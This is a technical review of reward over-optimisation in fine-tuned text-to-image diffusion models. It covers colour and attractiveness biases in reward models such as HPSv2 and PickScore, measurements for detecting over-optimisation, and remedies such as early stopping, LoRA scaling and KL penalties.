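Suppose that each image's training signal has two parts of length 1, one that increases colour and one that is specific to the image. Over the 256 images in a round of DDPO, the colour parts all point the same way and add up to a length of 256, while the image-specific parts point in unrelated directions and add up to only about √256 = 16. A small preference for colour could therefore dominate early training even if image-specific faults matter more to people.

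No experiment here measures this directly. Because colour is easy to change, a bias can grow quickly, but the reward must already contain that bias. If a reward favoured muted colours, the same mechanism would make the images less saturated. Wang and colleagues' run with UnifiedReward drifted towards a dark style, so optimisation does not always make images brighter.

### Rewards that do not follow the pattern

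The Aesthetic Score does not rise with guidance. In the SDXL averages, it stays near 6.1 up to a scale of 8.9 and falls to about 6.0 at the two highest scales. On the 30,000 COCO captions, it is 5.56 at a scale of 5.5 and 5.55 at 10.8. *Guidance Matters* calls it a fair evaluator for this reason, but it also barely changes as images deteriorate, so it is little help in detecting the deterioration. Its fall of 0.1 points is much smaller than the differences between subjects and styles.

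*Guidance Matters* makes conflicting claims about PickScore. A figure caption lists PickScore and the Aesthetic Score as exceptions to the rise in scores with guidance, but the discussion names PickScore, HPSv2 and ImageReward as strongly affected. The averages suggest why both claims could seem true. PickScore rises from 22.50 to 22.64 as the guidance scale goes from 5.5 to 8.9, but is no higher at larger scales. It appears to reward moderately strong guidance, but not further increases up to 20.

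In *Follow-Your-Preference*, Shen, Yuan and colleagues (2025) used Diffusion-DPO to tune two inpainting models, BrushNet and FLUX.1 Fill, which fill in a masked part of an image to match a prompt. For each masked image, they generated 16 versions and labelled the highest-scoring one as preferred and the lowest-scoring one as rejected. They repeated this with nine scorers.

In their sample images, HPSv2 led to bright light, intricate scenes and vivid colours, and PickScore led to dimmer light, simpler scenes and muted colours. They also had GPT-4, a vision-language model, rate the images out of 100 for appearance, structure and prompt match. Its ratings agreed with volunteers' choices on 86% of 500 pairs. On BrushBench, an inpainting benchmark, the results were:

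| Model | Source of labels | HPSv2 | PickScore | GPT-4's rating |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BrushNet | None (untuned) | 27.51 | 22.13 | 79.4 |
| BrushNet | HPSv2 | 27.82 | 22.14 | 79.9 |
| BrushNet | PickScore | 27.32 | 22.25 | 82.7 |
| FLUX.1 Fill | None (untuned) | 27.48 | 22.33 | 83.9 |
| FLUX.1 Fill | HPSv2 | 27.61 | 22.36 | 84.7 |
| FLUX.1 Fill | PickScore | 27.53 | 22.34 | 84.2 |

On BrushNet, training on PickScore's labels lowered the HPSv2 score below that of the untuned model, so the two rewards conflict there. On FLUX.1 Fill, training on either reward model's labels raised both scores. Shen and colleagues attribute the difference to the base models. BrushNet's images are already vivid, so optimising for HPSv2 makes them too vivid, while FLUX.1 Fill's are plainer and can benefit from some extra colour.

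### How far the inpainting evidence goes

In a sequel, *Follow-Your-Preference++*, Yuan, Shen and colleagues (2026) quantified these visual impressions by asking GPT-4 to rate the colour of images from the tuned models. BrushNet's images scored 81.3 after training on HPSv2's labels and 70.6 after training on PickScore's. With FLUX.1 Fill, the scores were 71.0 and 69.8, so the difference nearly disappeared on the stronger model. Ratings from Qwen3-VL, another vision-language model, put the rewards in the same order but with smaller differences.

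Yuan and colleagues do not report colour ratings for the untuned models, so we can't tell from these ratings whether PickScore makes images more muted than they were before tuning or only adds less colour than HPSv2 does. After searching for suitable settings, they also chose a learning rate for BrushNet that was 100 times as high for HPSv2 as for PickScore. If the colour ratings come from those runs, some of the difference could reflect how far each model had moved from its starting point. The runs in the table above all used the same settings, so this problem does not affect their scores.

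Yuan and colleagues also looked for the source of the difference in the data behind the rewards. They sampled 1,000 pairs from HPD v2 and 1,000 from Pick-a-Pic and had GPT-4 rate each image. The table shows how much higher the chosen images scored than the rejected ones:

| Training data | Brightness | Composition | Colour |
|---|---|---|---|
| HPD v2 (HPSv2) | 1.41 | 3.65 | 4.07 |
| Pick-a-Pic (PickScore) | 0.01 | 0.25 | −0.19 |

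In HPD v2, the chosen images have clearly higher colour ratings than the rejected ones, so HPSv2 could have learned its colour preference from this data. In Pick-a-Pic the gap is only −0.19, which should make a reward roughly neutral about colour. That fits PickScore's weak response to guidance, but would not explain an active preference for muted colours.

The gap in HPD v2 could also have several causes. Its annotators were told to put appearance before prompt match, which may have given colour more influence. Some image models may have produced pictures that were both duller and more distorted, and people may have rejected these for the distortion. GPT-4's "colour" rating may partly reflect how attractive the colours are rather than how intense they are. Measuring chroma in both datasets would easily settle this last point.

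The near-zero gap in Pick-a-Pic is evidence against a strong, universal preference for more intense colour, because users who chose freely between two images should have shown it too. However, the datasets differ in their images, users and instructions, and any of these differences could hide or create a preference.

### Averaging rewards with opposite biases

HPSv2 and PickScore seem to differ on colour, so combining them might cancel some of the bias. Shen and colleagues ranked the 16 versions of each image under all nine scorers, averaged the ranks, and trained on the best and worst versions. Because ranks share a common scale, a scorer that gives larger numbers does not dominate the average.

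On BrushBench, GPT-4 gave this ensemble 82.2 with BrushNet and 84.6 with FLUX.1 Fill. PickScore did slightly better with BrushNet and HPSv2 with FLUX.1 Fill, but the ensemble came close to the better reward both times. A developer could therefore use it without first finding out whether the base model's images need more colour or less. When Shen and colleagues increased the amount of preference data, GPT-4's ratings for the HPSv2 runs eventually fell while the automatic scores kept rising, and the ensemble was less prone to this decline.

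Averaging the scorers did not prevent over-optimisation. It can cancel opposing biases, but if most scorers favour intricate scenes, the average will too. Yuan and colleagues found that the plain ensemble still raised automatic scores while lowering GPT-4's ratings. They developed a calibrated version that scores each image by its average share of wins over the other versions and trains the model to match the difference between two images' scores. This gives each pair a finite target, which ordinary Diffusion-DPO lacks.

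With settings tuned for each method, calibration raised GPT-4's rating from 83.1 to 83.7 on BrushNet and from 87.6 to 88.5 on FLUX.1 Fill. The gain on BrushNet is smaller than the standard deviation of 0.9 that Yuan and colleagues report for the plain ensemble's rating. Removing one weak scorer, VQAScore, from the plain ensemble instead gave similar ratings of 83.7 and 89.0. VQAScore is the probability that a vision-language model answers "yes" when asked whether an image shows what the prompt describes. Yuan and colleagues also found that calibration could amplify biases the scorers share, and gave extra weight to two measures of prompt match to offset this. The choice of scorers therefore seems to matter at least as much as the formula that combines them.

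### Which rewards favour strong colour

The evidence that optimising for a reward makes images over-saturated is strongest for HPSv2. Its scores rise with guidance and usually rise when a photograph's saturation is increased, and tuning several models on it has produced vivid images. ImageReward's scores respond to guidance and saturation in the same way, but there is less evidence from tuning. HPSv3 has a weaker bias towards high guidance.

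It is doubtful that optimising for PickScore makes images saturated and high in contrast. PickScore gives higher scores to SDXL images when guidance is raised moderately, but on BrushNet it led to more muted images than HPSv2 did. Whether tuning on PickScore strengthens colours probably depends on the base model and the length of the run. For all of these rewards, the evidence for high contrast is weaker than the evidence for saturation, because none of the experiments changed light–dark contrast alone.

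The Aesthetic Score produces a different look. The drawings from the DDPO run, the digital-art terms in Promptist's prompts and the high scores of paintings and woodblock prints all suggest that it favours a type of picture rather than a level of colour. Long runs tend to produce images with similar style and lighting, as expected from a linear head. A muted oil painting might score as well as a vivid one, because both resemble oil paintings. A check for rising saturation could therefore miss over-optimisation of the Aesthetic Score.

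## How to detect over-optimisation

The training reward can rise whether the images are getting better or worse, so detecting over-optimisation requires measurements that were not used in training. More than one is needed, because a check on colour, for example, would miss a model tuned on the Aesthetic Score that turns every photograph into a muted oil painting. Only people can settle whether the images have got worse, but automatic measurements are practical to run throughout training and help a developer decide which images to show to people.

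### Fixed prompts, seeds and checkpoints

Before training, the developer fixes a set of prompts and a list of random seeds, which determine the starting noise. At regular intervals during training, the developer saves a checkpoint and uses it to generate an image for every combination of prompt and seed. The developer also does this once with the base model. With a deterministic sampler such as DDIM, any difference between two images with the same prompt and seed comes from the change in the weights.

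Passaro, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Distribution-Based Regularization for Reward Fine-Tuning Diffusion and Flow Models*, followed such a procedure with Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium. They used 256 prompts from each test set and 64 seeds per prompt, or 16,384 images per model and test set. They compared training methods at the first checkpoint where each run reached a given reward, because runs with higher rewards usually show more damage. They repeated their own runs three times, which shows how much results vary by chance.

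Evaluators need the base model's images because some faults are visible only by comparison. *Post-Training Frontier Text-to-Image Models by Composing Preference and Rubric Rewards* (2026) distinguishes faults that anyone can see in a single image, such as garbled text that the prompt did not ask for, from a gradual drift visible only beside the base model's image for the same prompt.

### Saturation and contrast

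Two simple statistics measure colour and contrast. For an image with N pixels and colour values between 0 and 1,

mean saturation = (1/N) Σᵢ (maxᵢ − minᵢ) / maxᵢ

where maxᵢ and minᵢ are the largest and smallest of pixel i's red, green and blue values. Grey pixels have a saturation of 0, pure red has 1, and black counts as 0. Contrast is the standard deviation of the image's brightness Y:

RMS contrast = √[(1/N) Σᵢ (Yᵢ − Ȳ)²]

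Y = 0.299 · red + 0.587 · green + 0.114 · blue

Ȳ is the average brightness. The highest possible contrast is 0.5, for an image that is half black and half white. *ReGain* (2026) uses both statistics to measure the effects of excessive guidance, and also measures the share of an image's variation that lies in fine detail. That share might reveal the small ornaments and lights that HPSv2 tends to encourage.

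*Eliminating Oversaturation and Artifacts of High Guidance Scales in Diffusion Models* (Sadat, Hilliges and Weber, 2024) introduced APG, the guidance method described in the previous section, and measured its effect with the same two statistics. For SDXL at a guidance scale of 15, replacing ordinary guidance with APG lowered mean saturation from 0.28 to 0.18 and contrast from 0.24 to 0.17. A change of 0.1 in either statistic is therefore large.

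The saturation formula can mislead on dark images. A pixel with a red value of 0.05 and no green or blue looks almost black but has a saturation of 1, so a model can raise its mean saturation by making images darker. Chroma, the measure Mullery and Whelan used, avoids this because it does not divide by brightness. *PDMD* (2026), a paper on faster video generation, reports both chroma and a second saturation measure, chroma divided by lightness. When one video model used 4 sampling steps instead of 50, this second measure rose from 0.59 to 1.23, while chroma rose only from 21.5 to 27.6. These figures imply that average lightness fell from about 37 to 22 on a scale of 100. Recording lightness would also reveal runs that drift towards dark images, as Wang and colleagues' run with UnifiedReward did.

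The useful measurement is the change from the base model on the same prompts. Images from different seeds of one prompt resemble each other, so the changes should be averaged within each prompt before computing the standard error. If saturation rises by 0.04 on average over 100 prompts, with a standard deviation of 0.10 between prompts, the standard error is 0.01 and the rise is unlikely to be due to chance. A steady rise from checkpoint to checkpoint is a reason to look at the images, but it does not prove that they are worse. *PDMD* similarly warns that lower saturation alone does not mean better quality.

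### Diversity across seeds

Passaro and colleagues measured diversity with DreamSim, a network trained to match human judgements of visual similarity. It turns each image into a vector, which they scale to length 1. The diversity of n images for one prompt is the average cosine distance between two of them:

D = average over all pairs of (1 − zᵢ · zⱼ) = [n / (n − 1)] · (1 − ‖z̄‖²)

where zᵢ is the vector of image i and z̄ is the average of the n vectors. D is 0 when all the vectors are identical. The second form is convenient because it needs one average instead of 2,016 comparisons for 64 images.

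Suppose a model draws "a castle on a cliff" in two compositions, equally often, and the distance between them is 0.6. The expected diversity is 0.30. If tuning makes one composition appear nine times out of ten, diversity falls to 0.11, although both still appear in a large enough sample.

Diversity falls by this much in practice. Passaro and colleagues measured a diversity of 0.30 for untuned Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium on GenEval prompts. After tuning raised the GenEval score to 0.95, diversity fell to 0.16 with Flow-GRPO and 0.10 with AWM.

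ImageReward and PickScore cannot detect when a model's images become too alike, because they score each image separately and would give every one of 64 copies of a good picture a good score. In Passaro's experiments, adding a term to preserve diversity raised diversity by up to 29% at the same training reward, while ImageReward and PickScore stayed at similar levels.

A check for over-optimisation can also miss most of the loss of diversity if it uses only general prompts. In one set of runs trained with a reward for legible text, diversity fell from 0.26 to 0.13 on prompts that asked for text, but only from 0.27 to 0.25 on DrawBench, a general set of prompts.

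*Traversing the Satisfaction-Diversity Frontier in Text-to-Image Diffusion* (2026), which includes tests on Stable Diffusion v1.5, measures diversity with two learned distances between images, DreamSim and LPIPS. It also reports the lowest reward in each batch, since a good average can hide a few failures.

### When a held-out reward is not independent

A held-out reward can share errors with the training reward. Let v be an image's true value, b a bias that both rewards share, and e₁ and e₂ errors of their own:

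training reward = v + b + e₁

held-out reward = v + b + e₂

Suppose that v, b and e₁ are independent and normally distributed with equal variances. Selecting images whose training reward is 3 points higher then raises each variable by 1 point on average. The held-out reward rises by 2 points, but only 1 of those points is a real improvement. With enough optimisation, b can keep rising after v has started to fall, and the held-out reward may not reveal the problem.

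HPSv2, PickScore and the Aesthetic Score all use CLIP image encoders and shrink the image to 224 by 224 pixels, so they may all miss the same malformed hand. *Explore or Converge?* (2026) uses ten measures to quantify reward hacking on several models, including Stable Diffusion v1.5 and SDXL. Four of them (the Aesthetic Score, PickScore, HPSv2 and CLIP similarity) rest on CLIP, so their agreement is weaker evidence than agreement among four independent measures. Passaro and colleagues apply a stricter rule and do not count a measure as held out if it uses the same encoder as the training reward or a closely related one.

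Rewards that share an encoder can move in opposite directions. In the noise-optimisation experiment by Hwang and colleagues, HPSv2 fell while the Aesthetic Score rose. A fall in a related reward is therefore a strong warning of over-optimisation, but a rise is only weak evidence that the images have improved.

Reward models with different encoders can still share biases that come from their annotators. If annotators for two datasets both chose the more attractive faces, both rewards can score such faces higher.

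### Prompt match and human comparison

An object detector, or a vision-language model that answers yes/no questions about the image, is a better check of prompt match than CLIP similarity, which is unreliable for positions and counts. The prompts should include subjects that a tuned model might make more appealing than requested, such as a dull room or an angry face.

The final check is a blind comparison. Judges see two images for the same prompt, in random order and without knowing which model made them. They say which they like better, which fits the prompt better and whether either contains damage. Asking these questions separately helps show why one image lost. Judges should also see some grids of images from each model, or they will not notice when a model's images look too alike.

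A tuned model can beat the base model and still be over-optimised, so judges should also compare checkpoints with each other. If people prefer the images from step 300 to those from step 600, the last 300 steps made the images worse. With 400 independent comparisons, a 60% win rate for the earlier checkpoint would be clear evidence of this, but 52% would not.

| Measurement | Pattern that signals trouble | What it can miss |
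|---|---|---|
| Held-out rewards | They level off or fall while the training reward rises | Biases shared with the training reward |
| Saturation, contrast and lightness | A steady drift from the base model's images | Changes in style, shape or content |
| Prompt match | Fewer requested objects, colours or positions | Damage to objects that are present |
| Diversity across seeds | A large fall, especially on prompts like those in training | Faults in individual images |
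| Blind human comparison | People choose an earlier checkpoint over a later one | Sameness, if people see one image at a time |

### Damaged bodies and objects

Hong and colleagues tracked eight measures while tuning Janus-Pro, which makes their work a good test of these checks. Janus-Pro is an autoregressive model, which builds an image piece by piece instead of removing noise, so details may differ for Stable Diffusion. In the HPS-only run described earlier, the Aesthetic Score rose with the reward while scores on the object and meaning checks fell. PickScore did not rise consistently, although it started from the same CLIP model as HPSv2. A developer who checked only the Aesthetic Score would have seen no problem, but also checking PickScore would have given them a reason to look at the images.

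Hong's team also trained Janus-Pro using rewards from an object detector, from a vision-language model that judged how well images matched the prompt, and from HPS and the detector together. Training with the object detector or the vision-language model alone produced simpler scenes and lowered the aesthetic scores. Combining HPS and the detector gave steadier, more moderate gains, but the images were still over-saturated.

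Damaged structure appeared with every reward. The images contained bent tennis rackets, duplicated limbs and a human body with a bear's head. To find out whether reward models notice such faults, Hong and colleagues collected 202 pairs of images. Each pair had the same prompt, and people had labelled one image as undamaged and the other as damaged. The table shows how often each reward model gave the undamaged image the higher score:

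| Reward model | Undamaged image higher | Tie | Damaged image higher | Accuracy (a tie counts as half) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Aesthetic Score | 84 | 0 | 118 | 42% |
| HPS | 108 | 0 | 94 | 53% |
| Object detector | 46 | 143 | 13 | 58% |
| UnifiedReward | 86 | 92 | 24 | 65% |
| ImageReward | 133 | 7 | 62 | 68% |
| ArtifactReward | 161 | 2 | 39 | 80% |

With 202 pairs, guessing would give 50% with a standard error of 3.5 points. The result for HPS is indistinguishable from guessing, so HPS did almost nothing to discourage the model from producing such damage. The Aesthetic Score is more than two standard errors below 50%, which suggests it slightly favours the damaged images, perhaps because they are more colourful or detailed. In one pair, for the prompt "a photo of a handbag left of a toaster", HPS gave the undamaged image 22.7 points and the damaged one 29.0.

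UnifiedReward and the object detector have a different weakness. They often gave the damaged and undamaged images the same score, and a tie provides no training signal against the damage. When the scores differed, the undamaged image scored higher nearly 80% of the time.

### ArtifactReward

ArtifactReward, the last row of the table, is Hong and colleagues' remedy. They show an image to Qwen2.5-VL-7B, a vision-language model, and ask whether it contains unrealistic faults. The score is the probability of "no" as a share of both answers:

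ArtifactReward = P(no) / [P(yes) + P(no)]

They used about 200 labelled images to improve the wording of the question automatically, without retraining the vision-language model. In each round, a program collects the images that the model misjudges with the current question, has a language model explain the errors and rewrite the question, and keeps the versions that best fit the labels. One resulting question covers lighting, blending and object placement, and includes an instruction to ignore deliberate artistic styles. The 80% accuracy could be an overestimate if the images used to improve the question overlap with the 202 test pairs.

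Hong's team then added ArtifactReward to the training reward and tested the results on WISE, where GPT-4o, a vision-language model, judges the images:

| Model | Training reward | Consistency | Realism | Aesthetic rating |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Janus-Pro-1B | None | 0.24 | 0.36 | 0.38 |
| Janus-Pro-1B | HPS | 0.30 | 0.45 | 0.61 |
| Janus-Pro-1B | HPS and ArtifactReward | 0.30 | 0.58 | 0.55 |
| Janus-Pro-7B | None | 0.43 | 0.55 | 0.55 |
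| Janus-Pro-7B | HPS | 0.42 | 0.47 | 0.65 |
| Janus-Pro-7B | HPS and ArtifactReward | 0.43 | 0.66 | 0.58 |

The larger model is the clearer example of over-optimisation. Tuning it on HPS made its images less realistic than the base model's, while their aesthetic rating rose by 0.10. The small model improved on all three measures, much as the weaker model did in Xue and colleagues' experiments.

Adding ArtifactReward raised realism by 0.12 on the small model and 0.19 on the large one, and lowered the aesthetic rating by about 0.07 on both. The ratings stayed above those of the untuned models, so only part of the gain from HPS was lost. Hong's team attributes the drop to less exaggerated colour. Human votes would make the evidence stronger, because GPT-4o and Qwen2.5-VL may miss similar flaws. ArtifactReward also cannot serve as a held-out check on a run that includes it in the training reward.

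### Attractive faces

Human comparisons have biases that reward models can learn. In *Attractive Faces Skew Text-to-Image Reward Models and Leaderboards*, Mannering, Huang and Prügel-Bennett (2026) tested whether people judge an image to be better when its face is more attractive. They recruited 51 people online and analysed the answers of 47. Each participant ranked the faces in 20 sets of four. The instructions said that all the faces were AI-generated, but two in each set were real photographs. Some participants ranked the images by fidelity and quality, and others by aesthetic preference. Participants then rated how attractive each face was from 0 to 100.

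The main analysis compared only the two real photographs in each set, so differences between real and generated images could not affect it. People tended to give the higher rank to the face they found more attractive. If attractiveness made no difference, a result this strong would occur about 0.2% of the time under the fidelity instruction and 0.06% under the aesthetic one. The effect was larger when people ranked by aesthetic preference, but it remained when they ranked by fidelity. Participants rated attractiveness after ranking the same faces, so their rankings may have influenced their ratings.

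To test reward models, Mannering and colleagues used an image-editing network to change 40 facial attributes one at a time in 100 faces, with four random edit strengths per attribute and face, giving 16,000 images. Of the 40 attributes, attractiveness had the highest correlation between edit strength and score for HPSv2.1 (0.68), PickScore (0.64) and HPSv3 (0.52). It ranked fourth for ImageReward (0.30), whose annotation instructions put more weight on fidelity, and was not in the top five for the Aesthetic Score or plain CLIP.

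An edit that makes a face more attractive may also change its sharpness or lighting, so the 0.68 correlation probably does not reflect attractiveness alone. Real photographs avoid this problem, and in two collections of them HPSv3 scores had a weaker but still clear correlation of 0.35 with human attractiveness labels.

The bias affects generated images too. When Mannering's team tuned Stable Diffusion v1.5 on HPSv2.1 with AlignProp, a separate network rated the faces as more attractive as training went on, and the faces became younger and more feminine. The team also used ReNO, which changes the starting noise but not the model's weights, with the prompt "a photo of an unattractive face". After 20 updates on HPSv2.1, the average predicted attractiveness of images from PixArt-α, another text-to-image model, had risen from 0.15 to 0.87 on a scale of 0 to 1. Their HPSv2.1 score had risen by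 6.4 points on the published scale, a large improvement, even though preference optimisation had overridden the prompt.

This also affects the human check. If tuning makes faces more attractive, raters may choose the tuned model's images even when the rest of the image is worse. Reporting results separately for prompts with and without people is a sensible precaution.

### Deliberately unattractive images

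*Position* (Guo, Qian and colleagues, 2025) extended the question from faces to whole pictures. The researchers took 300 COCO captions and had a language model rewrite each one to request features that people usually dislike, such as poor lighting, clashing colours or a gloomy mood. Image models made one picture from the original caption and one from the rewritten prompt. A vision-language model, whose judgements agreed well with people's, decided which picture fitted the rewritten prompt better. The scorers received the same rewritten prompt, so they should have given the higher score to the picture that the vision-language model chose.

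| Scorer | Correct picture scored higher (Guo) | Correlation with attractiveness edits (Mannering) |
|---|---|---|
| CLIP | 91% | 0.27 at most |
| PickScore | 85% | 0.64 |
| ImageReward | 76% | 0.30 |
| HPSv2.1 | 57% | 0.68 |
| HPSv3 | 38% | 0.52 |

CLIP identified the correct picture 91% of the time without any preference training, so understanding the prompt was not the main difficulty. HPSv3, a newer and generally more accurate scorer, did worse than guessing. PickScore did well on this test but responded strongly to attractive faces, so a scorer that passes one of these tests may still fail the other.

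Guo and colleagues also tested a version of FLUX.1-dev tuned with DanceGRPO, using HPSv2.1 and CLIP similarity as rewards. On about 64% of the rewritten prompts, its picture fitted the request no better than the picture it made from the original caption. They then asked for faces with particular emotions and scored the results with BLIP, an image–text model. Tuning raised the score for happy faces from 0.50 to 0.61 but lowered the score for angry faces from 0.51 to 0.27. However, tuning Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium on PickScore did not significantly reduce how often it followed the rewritten prompts.

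### A biased target or a bad measurement

One reply to both studies is that the scorers work as intended, since most people prefer attractive faces and well-lit pictures, and a program that predicts preferences should reflect that. Guo and colleagues partly agree. They attribute the behaviour to what developers chose to measure, not to a technical failure, but they object to letting average taste override a user's explicit request. A polished default does no harm to someone who asks for "a kitchen", but someone who asks for a grim, badly lit kitchen should get one.

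The reply is reasonable as an account of what the scorers measure, but it depends on their measuring majority taste accurately, and it does not show that majority taste is the right target. A scorer has a measurement error if its scores do not match the choices of people like its annotators who follow the same instructions. It has a biased target if its scores match those choices but the choices are not what the developer or user wants. More data of the same kind can reduce a measurement error, but it cannot correct a biased target and may make the scorer reproduce the bias more faithfully.

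The damaged images come mainly from errors in how the reward models measure human preference. HPSv2's annotators were told to choose the less distorted image, yet HPS did no better than chance on Hong and colleagues' pairs. Majority taste could justify the scores only if most people preferred the image with duplicated limbs.

People preferred attractive faces just as the scorers did, so the target itself seems to be biased. But participants who ranked by fidelity also favoured attractive faces, so the bias can enter as an error in the human answers before any model is trained. Mannering and colleagues propose that a score should depend on attractiveness only when the prompt asks for it. They add a multiple of the face's predicted attractiveness to each score, chosen to make the adjusted score nearly independent of attractiveness. For HPSv3 on faces from Stable Diffusion 3.5, this reduced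 the correlation between score and attractiveness from 0.33 to 0.09. The adjusted score predicts people's choices less well, which is acceptable only if attractiveness should not count.

HPSv2.1's low scores for deliberately unattractive images are harder to classify. Under the HPD v2 annotation rule, a more attractive image should win even when the other fits the prompt better, so HPSv2.1 may be scoring these images as intended. But in the human check in Guo's study, people judged which picture fitted the prompt, not which one they liked, so the check cannot show that most people would agree with the low scores. The annotators are also a narrow group. Guo and colleagues note that 89% of those for HPSv3 were between 18 and 40.

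A developer can separate the two problems in a tuned model by showing the same image pairs to two groups of people. One group follows the scorer's original annotation instructions, and the other judges whether the image is what the prompt's author asked for. If the first group disagrees with the scorer, the measurement is wrong. If the first group agrees with the scorer but the second does not, the scorer is predicting the wrong thing for that use.

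## How to limit over-optimisation

Training needs restraint even when the reward is accurate. In *Elucidating Optimal Reward-Diversity Tradeoffs in Text-to-Image Diffusion Models*, Jena, Taghibakhshi and colleagues (2024) prove that, for any reward and any training method, a model can maximise its average score only by producing top-scoring images every time. This also explains why Clark and colleagues could not keep images from becoming alike by randomly switching off 95% of the values in the aesthetic predictor. Averaged over the random choices, the altered predictor is just another reward with its own best image.

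Real networks move towards this limit during long training runs but do not reach it. The remedies differ in how much they lower the reward and how much computing time they add.

### Stopping early

The simplest remedy is to stop training early, which gives up only the reward that further training would have added. However, it is hard to know when to stop. The DDPO and AlignProp teams chose the stopping point by looking at images, but Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2024) object in *Confronting Reward Overoptimization for Diffusion Models* that manual inspection does not scale to many runs.

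In *Confidence-Aware Reward Optimization for Fine-Tuning Text-to-Image Models*, Kim, Jeong and colleagues (2024) select a checkpoint automatically. They count how many images at each checkpoint score higher than images from the base model, and keep the earliest checkpoint where this count reaches its maximum. If the count first reaches its maximum of 95 out of 100 at step 300, they keep that checkpoint, even if the average score keeps rising until step 1,000.

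This rule ignores gains on images that already score higher than the base model's, where much of the late over-optimisation happens. However, it still uses the training reward, so it counts a change that only exploits the reward's bias as an improvement. Applying the rule to a held-out reward would be safer.

Early stopping also works only if the run has a good stage to stop at. In Hwang and colleagues' noise-optimisation experiment without a penalty, most of the fall in the held-out rewards came in the first 100 updates, so stopping at 200 instead of 500 would have prevented little of it.

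### Scaling down the LoRA weights

If a developer has trained LoRA weights, they can weaken the tuning afterwards without any new training. Scaling multiplies the learned change BAx by a number s between 0 and 1, so that each tuned layer computes

Wx + s · BAx

At s = 0 this is the base model, and at s = 1 it is the fully tuned one. Jena and colleagues show that scaling resembles a penalty on the distance from the base model's weights. Let θ₀ be the base weights and θ\* the tuned weights, and suppose that θ\* is a minimum of the training loss. Near it, the loss is approximately a constant plus

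(θ − θ\*)ᵀ H (θ − θ\*)

where the matrix H describes how steeply the loss rises in each direction. Adding the penalty a(θ − θ₀)ᵀ H (θ − θ₀) and setting the gradient to zero gives

θ = θ₀ + (θ\* − θ₀) / (1 + a)

This is LoRA scaling with s = 1/(1 + a), so halving the weights corresponds to a = 1.

Under the same approximation, the scaled model keeps 1 − (1 − s)² of the reward gain, which is 94% at s = 0.75, 75% at s = 0.5 and 44% at s = 0.25. If tuning had raised HPSv2 from 27.7 to 31.7, halving the LoRA weights would lower it to about 30.7.

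These shares are optimistic for a run whose reward was still climbing when it ended, because its weights had not reached a minimum. The loss of reward may then be closer to proportional, so that halving the weights would give about half the gain. Measuring the score at a few values of s takes little time and shows how much of the gain remains.

### Adding a KL penalty

A KL penalty restrains the model during training, as in the KL-regularised objective described earlier. In place of the exact KL divergence, Jena and colleagues use the difference between the two models' noise guesses:

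λ · Σₜ ‖ε̂_q(zₜ, t, c) − ε̂_p(zₜ, t, c)‖²

Here q is the tuned model, p is the base model and λ is the strength of the penalty. The experiments covered eight values of λ, from 0.1 to 50, on Stable Diffusion v1.4 and SDXL. SDXL produced good images at λ = 10, but Stable Diffusion v1.4 broke down at that setting and did best at 0.1. A stronger penalty should keep a model closer to its starting point, so this breakdown looks more like unstable training than over-optimisation.

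Developers therefore have to search for λ again whenever they change the model, and perhaps whenever they change the reward. Each value of λ took four hours on eight H100 GPUs, so the eight values took 256 GPU-hours in total.

The clearest test of how much the penalty matters comes from Deng, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *PRDP*. Their method generates several images for each prompt and compares them in pairs. For images a and b, it trains the model to satisfy

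ln[q(a) / p(a)] − ln[q(b) / p(b)] = [r(a) − r(b)] / β

where the probabilities are those of the whole denoising paths. If the equation holds for every pair, the model is the exact solution of the KL-regularised objective for those paths. As before, a larger β means a stronger penalty.

Deng and colleagues tuned Stable Diffusion v1.4 on the Aesthetic Score, with 45 animal names as prompts and 128,000 scored images per run. With DDPO, which had no KL penalty, the model ended up generating similar images for all the animals, regardless of the prompt. PRDP with a KL penalty weight of β = 0.1 had the same result but reached a higher Aesthetic Score than DDPO. With β = 10, PRDP's images still showed the right animals, and their Aesthetic Score was well above the base model's. Scores on the two held-out rewards, HPSv2 and PickScore, rose as β increased.

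PRDP and DDPO differ in more than the penalty, so comparing them gives only weak evidence that the penalty limits over-optimisation. The two PRDP runs are much better evidence because they differ only in β. The run with the stronger penalty had a lower Aesthetic Score than the run at β = 0.1, but this is acceptable because much of the extra score at β = 0.1 came from images that didn't match their prompts.

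Copying β = 10 into another program could be a mistake, because the formula adds the log-probabilities over all 50 denoising steps, while the code that Deng's team published averages them. A β of 10 in the code is therefore equivalent to 0.2 in the formula. A value of 0.2 is also more plausible. If the Aesthetic Scores for one prompt follow a normal distribution with a standard deviation of 0.5, the ideal tuned model raises the average by 0.25/β. That is 1.25 points at β = 0.2, but only 0.025 at β = 10, which is too small to notice.

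### What a KL penalty cannot prevent

A KL penalty measures how far the fine-tuned model has moved from the base model, but not whether the change is good. The penalty is the same for removing malformed hands as for adding excessive colour if both changes move the model's probabilities equally far from the base model's.

The KL penalty is also weak against faults that the base model already produces. Suppose that 10% of the base model's images are over-saturated and that their reward is 3β higher than that of the other images. The ideal tuned model multiplies their odds by e³ ≈ 20, so they become 69% of its output. This change has a KL divergence of only about 1.0, roughly the same as choosing the best of six images. A penalty strong enough to prevent it would also prevent most useful tuning.

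Jena and colleagues passed the gradients of both the reward and the penalty back through only the last sampling step, because this made training the most stable and gave high rewards. The penalty therefore restrained the early steps, which determine the image's composition, only indirectly, through the weights that all steps share.

### Rewards for each denoising step

DDPO gives every denoising step the same reward, computed from the finished image. Zhang and colleagues suspect that this contributes to over-optimisation, and their method, TDPO, gives each step its own. A small second network, the critic, looks at the partly denoised image and predicts the final score. The reward for the step is then

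final score − predicted score

If the critic predicts an Aesthetic Score of 6.0 and the finished image gets 6.5, the step receives the difference, 0.5. TDPO also updates the weights after every denoising step, for 100 updates per round instead of the 2 in the DDPO code used for comparison.

A variant, TDPO-R, gives the critic's active neurons new random weights every ten rounds and does not reset the dormant ones. Zhang's team had expected resetting dormant neurons to help, because earlier work on reinforcement learning had found them harmful. In their tests, resetting dormant neurons made over-optimisation worse, and resetting all neurons also made it worse, but by less. They suggest that active neurons overfit to early training while dormant ones limit over-optimisation, but they did not test this directly.

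They compared the methods on Stable Diffusion v1.4 after each had reached an Aesthetic Score of about 7:

| Method | Images at an Aesthetic Score of 6.9 to 7.1 |
|---|---|
| AlignProp | One fixed painting style |
| DDPO | Photographic, with similar sunlight and grassy backgrounds, even for "shark" and "fish" |
| TDPO and TDPO-R | Paintings and photographs, with more varied backgrounds that suit the animal |

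Zhang's team describes the AlignProp and DDPO images as showing "saturation" in style, background and sunlight, meaning sameness rather than strong colour. The TDPO and TDPO-R images were also a better match for new prompts such as "A green colored rabbit".

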